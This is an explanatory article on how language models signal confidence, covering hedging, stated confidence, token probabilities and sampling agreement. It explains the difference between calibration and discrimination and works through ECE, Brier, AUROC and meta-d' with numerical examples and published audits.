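# Relative confidence ordering and absolute hedging in language-model answers

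## What a model's confidence signals are and how order differs from level

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are right. Some statements in an answer are qualified with words such as "probably" or "I think" and others are not, and a person who has to act on the answer wants to know how to interpret the difference.

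Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. It answers that the bridge opened in 1890, that John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, that it probably cost a little over three million pounds and that, "I think", 57 men died building it. To decide whether to check the death toll before the opening date, the reader needs only the order of the model's confidence in the two claims. To judge how likely the death toll is to be wrong, the reader needs the level of confidence, which is harder to get because the amount of doubt in a model's prose depends on more than the model's knowledge. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide for developers, includes a sample instruction for legal, financial and other sensitive work that tells the model to reread its draft, look for words like "always" and "guaranteed", and soften them. Adding this instruction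 makes the same model's prose more cautious. But a model that hedges nearly everything, or nearly nothing, might still show more confidence in its true statements than in its false ones, and a reader could then use the differences while ignoring the overall tone.

A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that someone could mark correct or incorrect. The bridge answer contains four claims. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) breaks a response into individual assertions, while Liu and Cohan (2026) score whole sentences in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, so two facts in one sentence share a score.

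A *hedge* is a word or phrase that signals uncertainty about a claim; many papers call it an epistemic marker. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes any wording that softens a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". Of these two, only "possibly" bears on confidence, because "The bridge is possibly unsafe" expresses doubt about a claim, while "The bridge is somewhat unsafe" makes a milder claim without expressing doubt. The lack of a hedge can also carry information, so Liu and Cohan treat it as a marker too.

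The *hedging level* is how confident or doubtful a model sounds overall, averaged over its claims. The *confidence ordering* is the ranking of those claims by how much confidence the model signals in each. Any set of signals yields an ordering, perhaps with many ties, but the ordering is useful only if true claims tend to rank above false ones. Machine-learning researchers call this property discrimination, and psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is a different property, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, claims it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

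### Four signals of confidence

Hedging words are the confidence signal already present in the answer. A model may write "I am not very sure" before a date, and the reader then trusts the date less. To rank claims this way, a researcher has to decide which phrases express more doubt than others, and Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, point out that such phrases are not directly comparable across answers. They describe several ways to convert the phrases into numbers ("I am not very sure" might become 0.3). People can assign a number to each phrase, a researcher can learn the numbers from a small set of answers already marked right or wrong, or a second model can score the phrase in context.

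Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is a number or category that the model gives when someone asks how sure it is, for example "I'm 70% sure". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, then asks for a score from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". Other versions ask for several candidate answers and a share of belief for each. Wang and Zhang give the example of a model that splits its belief into 0.62 on Paris, 0.18 on London, 0.05 on Berlin and 0.15 on none of these. This kind of request forces the model to consider alternatives before it settles on a number. But the number is still text that the model writes, and it may reflect a learned style of talking more than anything the model has worked out about its answer.

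A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before producing one. A researcher can use the probabilities of the answer's own tokens as a confidence signal. In a multiple-choice test, this means comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For open questions, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a second method, called p(true), in which the model answers and is then asked whether its answer is true. The score is the probability it assigns to "true". Interfaces usually report the logarithm of a probability, so the researcher has to convert it back; a log probability of −0.22 corresponds to about 0.80. The two methods measure different things, because the probability of the answer's own text also drops when there are several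 good ways to phrase the same fact, which doesn't indicate doubt about the fact.

Sampling agreement ignores what the model reports about itself. The researcher puts the same question many times and looks at how far the answers agree. In Liu and Cohan's version, a second model checks each sentence of the original answer against *K* fresh answers, and the confidence score is

confidence = 1 − (number of fresh answers that contradict the sentence) / *K*.

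If three of ten fresh answers give a different death toll for the Forth Bridge, the sentence about the death toll scores 0.7. A fresh answer that never mentions the death toll counts in its favour because it does not contradict the sentence. If the model makes the same mistake every time, that mistake scores 1.

The four signals can disagree. For example, a model can write "certainly" and state 95% confidence, yet give three different dates in ten attempts at the same question. Because each signal can produce a different ordering, any finding about "the model's confidence ordering" is a finding about the signal used to produce it.

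### Who can obtain them

A chat user sees the model's hedges and can ask it to state its confidence. They can also ask the same question in a few new conversations and compare the answers by eye, which is a crude form of sampling agreement. Doing this for thousands of claims is a job for a developer, who sends requests to the model from a program, or an overseer, a person or automated system that checks the model's output. Each extra sample also costs money.

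Ordinary chat windows don't show token probabilities, and companies have been withdrawing them from developers too. GPT-5.2 returned log probabilities only when the developer set its "reasoning effort", the amount of working it does before answering, to none. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps that condition, but the two strongest models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, can't be set to none, so neither returns log probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna can be. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, lists the fields for requesting log probabilities as "Ignored". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why the newest Gemini models returned no log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned them. The reply was that this is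 intended for all the 3.X models.

So an outside overseer of one of these models mostly works with the same signals a patient chat user could collect, but in larger quantities. The companies can read their own models' probabilities, and anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to download) on their own machines can read that model's probabilities too.

### The same order at two levels

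Imagine two models that give the same four claims about the Forth Bridge. Each adds a phrase and, when someone asks, a percentage.

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1890 | "definitely", 99% | "probably", 70% |
| Fowler and Baker designed it | no hedge, 97% | "I think", 60% |
| It cost a little over £3 million | "almost certainly", 94% | "possibly", 40% |
| 57 men died building it | "very likely", 90% | "I'm really not sure, but", 30% |

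Model A sounds much surer than Model B, with an average confidence of 95% compared with 50%. Yet they rank the claims identically, so a reader who has time to check only one claim would check the death toll with either model. If three quarters of such claims turn out to be true over many answers, Model A is 20 points too confident and Model B is 25 points too doubtful, but these errors don't affect the ranking.

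More generally, applying a strictly increasing function can change every score in a list without changing the order of the claims. Halving all the scores does this, and so does squaring them when they lie between 0 and 1. Wang and Zhang use the same fact to handle methods that produce an uncertainty score, where high means doubtful. They reverse the direction of these scores so that they can be treated as confidence scores.

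Order and level are not fully separable, though. A function that is flat over part of its range makes different scores equal and permanently erases their order. A model that answers 95% to everything has a level but no ordering, as does a model that puts "may" in every sentence because it was instructed to be cautious. Saturation, the crowding of scores near the top of the scale, is the numerical form of this problem. A very high or very low level of hedging therefore leaves less room for the wording to convey an order, even if the underlying token probabilities still differ from claim to claim.

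### Three comparisons

People discussing whether a model "knows what it knows" often switch between three comparisons, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The reader of the bridge answer compares claims within one answer to decide which sentence to check first. The topic, instructions and writing style are the same throughout, so much of what shifts the overall level of confidence affects every claim alike.

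When an overseer compares answers across many subjects, a difference in the level of hedging between subjects can be mistaken for a difference in confidence. Suppose a model hedges all its medical answers heavily and its history answers hardly at all. Within each subject, it may express more confidence in its true claims than in its false ones, but in the pooled list a doubtful date can rank above a well-established fact about a drug. One response is to have the model do the comparing. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) proposes showing a model two questions with its answers to both, asking which answer it is more confident in, and combining many such choices into a score for each question. The argument is that choosing between two questions may be easier for a model than giving a number on an absolute scale, since the other question gives it something to measure against.

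If someone merges the table's two columns into one list, the difference in level puts Model B's highest-ranked claim, at 70%, below Model A's lowest-ranked, at 90%, although each model's own ranking is unchanged. A buyer may instead want to know which model has the better ordering, but the answer depends on how each researcher obtained the confidence scores. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that differences in prompts, tasks and methods of eliciting confidence make results on different models hard to compare.

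### Two positions

One view is that the ordering is the usable part of the signal and the level is a nuisance that someone can correct afterwards. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, supply the main argument for it. Calibration, they write, can often be improved after the fact by a technique such as Platt scaling, which takes cases with known outcomes and fits a curve that converts a raw score *s* into a probability:

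*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)).

The constants *a* and *b* come from the data. As long as *a* is positive, the curve always rises, so it can lower Model A's confidence and raise Model B's without reordering any claims. For the same reason, it can't help a model that ranks its claims badly. On their account, improving the ranking typically takes changes to the model's training or design. If that is right, a buyer should care more about ranking, because it is harder to repair. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Metacognitive sensitivity* about when people should trust advice from an AI system. The view also allows a model to use words in its own way. Liu and Cohan describe a model that writes "perhaps" whenever its confidence is high. A newcomer would misread it, but someone who had learned its habits would not.

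The opposing view is that the ordering is too weak or too unstable to use without the level. It is weak if confidence in true and false claims overlaps so much that the ranking is barely better than a random one, or if too many claims tie. It is unstable if the ranking depends on how confidence is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, raise this second concern by holding each answer fixed and varying the context in which they read its token probability. If the ranking changes with the context, it partly reflects the measuring procedure. The model's hedging habits may also differ from task to task, in which case learning how much confidence its "perhaps" indicates in one task won't help a reader in another.

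Even a strong and stable ordering doesn't show which answers are reliable enough to accept. In Li and Steyvers's model of decision-making, a person who would be right 80% of the time without help should accept the language model's answer only where it is right at least that often. This person can infer from the ordering that answers with higher confidence are safer, but to find the cutoff they also need to know how often the language model is right when it states 60% or writes "I think". A company can work this out from a few thousand checked answers, but a person can't work it out from a single answer about a bridge.

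## How calibration and discrimination are measured

Four common measures score a model's confidence once its claims have been marked right or wrong, and they regularly differ on which model is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the level of confidence, AUROC and the area under the risk-coverage curve depend only on how the claims rank by confidence, and the Brier score depends on both.

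The following example shows how a model's calibration and discrimination can differ. Three models make the same ten claims, six of which are correct, and attach a confidence to each. The claims are ordered from most to least confident according to models A and B, which rank them the same way.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
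| Model A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With ten claims, a reader can check every figure by hand, but a real evaluation would need far more. In the formulas, *n* is the number of claims, *c*ᵢ is the confidence in claim *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if claim *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't.

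### Four scores for the same ten claims

To compute ECE, a researcher sorts the claims into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are correct. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, write this as

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

where *n*_b is the number of claims in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of them that are correct and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. All of model A's scores fall in the top bin. Their average is 0.945 and 60% of the claims are correct, so A's ECE is 0.345. Model C also uses a single bin, but its average confidence is exactly its accuracy and its ECE is zero. Model B's scores spread over six bins and give an ECE of 0.255. This last number rests on a convention, because several of B's scores lie exactly on the edge between two bins and the calculation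 puts them in the upper one. Putting them in the lower one changes the ECE to 0.295.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. Model A pays almost nothing for its correct claims (0.0001 for the first) and a great deal for its errors (0.92 for the fourth), and its average is 0.34. Model B scores 0.23 and model C 0.24. The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks, which is that a model can't improve its expected score by misreporting. Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true and the model states *q*. Its expected penalty is

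*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and this is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. With ECE, a model that could tell its true claims from its false ones perfectly would gain nothing over model C, which can't tell them apart at all but knows its average accuracy.

AUROC compares claims in pairs. Each pair has one correct claim and one incorrect claim. The pair counts 1 if the correct claim has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are tied and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average over all pairs:

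AUROC = (1 / *n*₊*n*₋) Σ [1 if *c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ, ½ if *c*ᵢ = *c*ⱼ, 0 if *c*ᵢ < *c*ⱼ]

Here *i* runs over the *n*₊ correct claims and *j* over the *n*₋ incorrect ones. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The first three claims are correct and each outranks all four errors, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. Claims 5 and 6 outrank three errors each and claim 8 outranks two, so the total is 20 and the AUROC of both A and B is 20/24, or 0.83. In model C every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

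AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A researcher draws the curve by moving a confidence threshold from high to low and plotting the share of all correct claims that fall above it against the share of all incorrect claims that do. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half.

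A risk-coverage curve is closer to how somebody might use the scores. They accept the *k* claims with the highest confidence and set the rest aside. Coverage is *k*/*n*, the share accepted, and risk is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. One common way to compute the area is to average the risk over every possible cutoff:

AURC = (1/*n*) Σ_k (errors among the top *k* claims) / *k*

For models A and B, the risk is zero through the first three claims, rises to 0.25 at the fourth, then varies between 0.17 and 0.33 before reaching 0.40 when all ten are accepted. The average risk is 0.19. Model C gives no basis for choosing among its claims, and accepting them at random gives an expected risk of 0.40 at any coverage.

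| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.345 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.255 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

So the perfectly calibrated model is the one whose confidence doesn't help in deciding what to check. It also gets a better Brier score than model A, because A's extreme overconfidence worsens its score more than its good ordering improves it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of imaginary models to argue that the less useful model can get the better ECE.

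AURC depends on a model's accuracy as well as its ranking, so a more accurate model gets a lower AURC even when its ranking is no better. Even a perfect ranking of these ten claims, with all four errors at the bottom, would have an AURC of 0.11, because the errors must be included as coverage approaches 100%. AURC is therefore a fair way to compare two confidence signals on the same answers, but a poor way to compare how well two models with different accuracy rank their claims.

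### Why rescaling is harmless and rounding isn't

Each of model B's scores is five times model A's score, minus 4.35. This function is strictly increasing, so it keeps the claims in the same order and neither creates nor breaks ties. Every pair in the AUROC formula therefore counts the same for both models, and so their AUROC is the same. Their AURC is also the same, since the top *k* claims are the same for both. ECE and the Brier score differ because they depend on the values of the scores.

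Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give this invariance as one reason the curve is popular in medicine, weather forecasting and credit scoring. Another reason they give is that the curve doesn't depend on how common the two outcomes are. Copying every wrong claim in the example five times would therefore leave AUROC at 0.83 but greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

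Rounding never reverses the order of two claims, but it can make them tie. If model A's scores are rounded to the nearest 0.05, the top two claims become 1.00, the next five become 0.95 and the last three become 0.90. Claim 3 scored higher than claim 4 before rounding, and now they tie. The result over all 24 pairs is 18/24, so AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.75. The same rounding leaves model B at 0.83, since its scores are already multiples of 0.05. Truncating A's scores to one decimal place turns all ten into 0.9, which makes A as uninformative as C.

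When rounding creates a tie, the pair's score falls by half a point if the pair was correctly ordered and rises by half a point if it was wrongly ordered. Rounding can therefore raise AUROC by chance, but it usually lowers the AUROC of a better-than-chance ranking, because such a ranking has more correctly ordered pairs than wrongly ordered ones.

### Ties in practice

Language models round their own confidence scores to a few values. Dai and Wang asked six models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 on each question in three benchmarks, and each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of all its scores. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

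Clustering like this makes ECE unstable. If most claims share two or three confidence values, a small shift in a bin's edge can move much of the data into another bin. Dai and Wang calculated ECE several ways from the same set of GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidence on a general-knowledge test. They got 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that held equal numbers of answers instead of covering equal ranges of confidence, the ECE fell to 0.051. A gap of two or three hundredths between two published ECEs could easily come from different binning.

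By convention, AUROC gives ties half credit, as in the formula above. On the plotted curve, this means joining the points on either side of a group of ties with a straight line. Gneiting and Vogel justify the line by noting that a user can reach any point on it by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends.

There is less agreement about area measures based on accuracy. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, study the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed. It plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected, so a higher area is better. They found that some published code joins the points with straight lines, while other code uses steps, where accuracy stays flat until the next threshold the scores allow. The choice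 makes a large difference for model C, whose accuracy is 0.6 when nothing is rejected and, by convention, 1 when everything is. A straight line between those two points encloses an area of 0.80, close to the 0.83 that models A and B get by the same method. But rejecting half of C's claims at random leaves its expected accuracy at 0.6, while the line puts it at 0.8. With steps, C gets 0.60 and the other two get 0.81.

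The problem also shows up in real data. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence score from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on four classification tasks. Agreement among four sampled answers, which can take very few values, ranked first with straight lines (an area of 0.808) but last with steps (0.683). Token probabilities, which have almost no ties, scored 0.723 either way. Steps seem clearly better in this setting, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to AUROC, where the straight line describes something a user could do.

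Ties limit the user as well as the researcher. On one of the four tasks, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers gave 97.9% accuracy. Anyone who wanted at least 98% had to go to the next threshold and reject 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a partial remedy for people with access to token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned probabilities to the other digits it might have written, and a researcher can average over those:

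confidence = 10 × (expected tens digit) + (expected units digit)

This increased the number of values from eight to 630 and cut the rejection rate needed for 98% accuracy to 28.1%. It improved the ordering only slightly, raising average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. Most of the benefit came from having more possible thresholds.

### Splitting the Brier score into level and order

Since the Brier score mixes calibration with ordering, a single figure doesn't reveal which of them is at fault. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them in 1973. To apply it, a researcher groups claims that have the same confidence and finds the share of correct claims in each group. Call that share *f*ᵢ for every claim in the group, and call the overall accuracy *ȳ*. Then

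Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)²

resolution = (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

uncertainty = *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

Reliability measures how far the stated confidence is from the true success rate of claims with that confidence, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the success rate varies between groups of claims with different stated confidence, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for every confidence signal attached to the same answers.

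Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, give a short proof. Each error *y*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ is the sum of (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) and (*f*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ). Squaring this sum produces the two squares and a cross term, which adds up to zero because the outcomes in each group average *f*ᵢ. The average of (*f*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)² is reliability. The average of (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)² is the spread of outcomes within groups, which equals the total spread, *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*), minus the spread between groups, which is resolution.

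Model C has one group, with confidence 0.6 and success rate 0.6. Its reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its Brier score of 0.24 consists entirely of the uncertainty term. The Brier scores of models A and B are harder to split into these terms because no two claims from the same model share a confidence score. Each claim is then its own group with a success rate of 0 or 1, so the formula gives both models perfect resolution, which is plainly wrong.

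The usual fix is to group scores into bins, as for ECE, but this ignores differences within a bin. All ten of model A's scores fall in one bin, so its resolution is zero even though its AUROC is 0.83. The three terms also add up to the Brier score of a model that gives every claim its bin's average confidence, which for A is 0.36 instead of the true 0.34. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 2026 paper on reasoning models, the difference between the two scores was 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence with ten bins.

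Prati and Johari describe an alternative without bins, called isotonic regression. It fits the success rates that best match the outcomes without letting a higher score have a lower rate. Where claims with lower scores succeeded more often than claims with higher scores, it pools neighbouring claims and gives them all their average success rate. For models A and B, the fitted rates are 1 for claims 1 to 3, 2/3 for claims 4 to 6, 1/2 for claims 7 and 8, and 0 for claims 9 and 10.

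| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2272 | 0.1233 | 0.2400 | 0.3439 |
| B | 0.1146 | 0.1233 | 0.2400 | 0.2313 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |

A and B have the same resolution because the fit uses only the order of their scores. They differ in reliability, which is the part that recalibration can repair. Replacing the raw scores with the fitted rates would give both models a Brier score of 0.117 and leave C at 0.24. The 0.117 is optimistic because the fit is scored on the same ten outcomes used to produce it, and a fair test would need new claims.

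Resolution and AUROC are related, but resolution computed over groups or bins ignores whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones. A model that gave a confidence of 0 to every true claim and 1 to every false one would have the highest possible resolution and an AUROC of zero.

### An audit of five small models

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applies this decomposition in an audit of five Qwen2.5 models, which are small by current standards at 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from six sets: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure subjects, deliberately difficult short questions, school arithmetic, easier mathematics problems, and harder mathematics problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, 100 of them kept for the final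 test.

The study compared three confidence signals. For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", each standing for a fixed probability. Sampling agreement was measured across ten answers to the same question. The third signal came from a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations before the model starts to answer.

Ghosh and colleagues predicted in advance that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. The prediction failed, and the three signals' ECEs over the whole test set were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate. Each ECE covered a different set of questions, so they also looked at the 842 questions for which they had all three signals.

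| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE of the three and sampling agreement the worst, but the Brier score reverses that order. Sampling agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence, and this advantage (0.032) is five times its disadvantage in reliability (0.006). About 28% of the answers were correct, so uncertainty is 0.202 in every row. The terms add up to the Brier scores to within about 0.001.

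Stated confidence had a low ECE for much the same reason as model C. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set that these questions came from, stated confidence never rose above 0.5 and mostly stayed close to the average accuracy.

Ghosh and colleagues refer to "calibrated verbal confidence", which suggests that they recalibrated the scores within each combination before computing the figures in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that these models state well-calibrated confidence when simply asked. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 answers were 90 or higher, far above the models' accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also found a high reliability error and low resolution for stated confidence, and attributed the error to systematic overconfidence.

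Recalibrating each combination separately also adds information that the raw signal may not have contained, because it raises scores on an easy question set and lowers them on a hard one. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe across the test set was 0.086 before recalibration and 0.83 after. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty, which probably also account for some of the resolution in every row of the table. That part should be similar for all three signals, so removing it would probably increase sampling agreement's relative lead.

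The audit also tested whether three formats for expressing confidence measure the same thing. Besides the number and the five labels, it used a game in which the models could answer or pass, with a correct answer scoring 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. If the formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions similarly, and Ghosh and colleagues had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the game, and −0.07 between the number and the game.

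Ties explain only part of this. The numbers cluster near the top and the game has only two outcomes, which limits how high a correlation can go. But under these rules, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. The models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. An AUROC computed from one format may therefore reveal little about the ordering that another format would give.

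About 7% of the way through the network's layers, the probe could already predict whether the ten sampled answers to a factual question would disagree. For mathematics, it could do so only from 28%. But in nine of eleven factual cases, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the 7% depth. The early signal may therefore reflect that some questions look hard, which a model could detect without self-knowledge.

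All of this comes from one model family, and the 842 questions come from ten of the 30 combinations. The gap between stated confidence and sampling agreement may well be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

### Why AUROC moves with accuracy

AUROC does not depend on the number of errors as such, but it does depend on the kind of error. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a person guessing on a two-option task. Half the answers are right by luck, and nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so no amount of self-knowledge could raise this person's AUROC above 0.5.

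Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, extends this to tasks where people do better than chance. On each trial the person receives some noisy evidence, a number *x*. For one type of stimulus, *x* is drawn from a bell curve centred on the left, and for the other, from a bell curve centred on the right. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ and measures how easy the stimuli are to tell apart. The person answers according to which side of the midpoint between the centres *x* falls on, and is more confident the further *x* is from the midpoint. When *d*′ is large, *x* rarely falls on the wrong side, and when it does it is usually close to the midpoint, so errors tend to come with low confidence.

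An ideal observer who follows this rule has an accuracy of 69% and an AUROC of about 0.66 when *d*′ is 1. When *d*′ is 2, accuracy rises to 84% and AUROC to about 0.80. The observer's self-knowledge is perfect in both cases, so AUROC rises only because the task is easier.

Language models show a similar pattern, with exceptions. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC across models on the multiple-choice benchmark CosmosQA, although three Llama models had low accuracy and a high AUROC. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano (96.3% against 94.4%) but had a lower AUROC (0.79 against 0.87). Mini made four errors on the 108 questions and nano made six, so one unusual error could change either AUROC substantially. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the same questions,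 so its AUROC is undefined because there are no incorrect answers to compare with correct ones.

AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. A test that combines trivial questions with nearly impossible ones includes pairs that are easy to rank, so a model's AUROC can be high even if it can't rank claims of similar difficulty.

### What meta-*d*′ corrects for

Psychologists deal with the effect of task performance by measuring both abilities in the same units. They first compute *d*′ from the answers:

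*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the person gives the second answer when it is right, the false-alarm rate is how often they give it when it is wrong, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. They then look at the confidence ratings and ask what *d*′ an ideal observer would need in order to produce them. The result is meta-*d*′. The ratio of the two,

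*M*-ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

is 1 if the confidence ratings use all the information that was available for the answers, and lower if they waste some.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured *M*-ratio and AUROC for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their *M*-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with *d*′, so it largely reflected how well the model did the task. The two measures disagreed in one comparison, where Mistral on the speech task had a higher *M*-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the sentiment task.

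Whether to use AUROC or the *M*-ratio depends on the purpose. A researcher comparing how well models judge their own answers needs a measure like the *M*-ratio, which corrects for task performance. A user deciding which of a model's answers to check is better served by AUROC on their own kind of question, because a good ordering is equally useful to them whether it comes from self-knowledge or from an easy task. The correction is imperfect, and Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the *M*-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and overall confidence.

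A more serious limit is that meta-*d*′ needs a task with two possible answers. A question such as when a bridge opened doesn't offer two options, so it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Some researchers work around this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli. Cacioli objects that *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which pushes their ratio towards 1 regardless of the model. Dai and Wang define their hit rates this way, so their *M*-ratios are hard to interpret, including the rise they report from 0.92 to 0.95 when GPT-5.2 used a scale of 0 to 20.

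Cacioli's alternative comes from information theory. It divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

*I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

The result is 0 for a model like C and 1 if confidence fully determines whether an answer is correct. On a set of trivia questions, four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30, using token probabilities as the confidence signal. AUROC, a simpler measure, ranked the four models in the same order.

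A marking error had a larger effect. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The automatic marker had rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, which penalised the wordiest model, Mistral-7B. Better marking raised Mistral's accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79, moving it from first place to third. The pattern weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second set.

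## What sets the overall level of hedging

There is good evidence that training, instructions and the wording of a question can change how much a model hedges overall without changing what it knows. This is a reason to treat the overall level of hedging as a matter of style and set it aside. But the same influences sometimes also change how the model ranks its claims by confidence, and the overall level does provide a little information about what the model knows.

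### Training on human preferences

A company builds a chatbot in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The second, post-training, teaches the base model to behave as an assistant, usually from examples of good replies and then from people's choices between pairs of replies. To use those choices, engineers often train a reward model, a separate program that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

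OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare GPT-4's confidence before and after post-training. It measures confidence as the probability the model assigned to each of the options A to D. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers, but afterwards they matched it much less closely. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams in the same report, so post-training had changed the model's confidence without much changing what it could answer.

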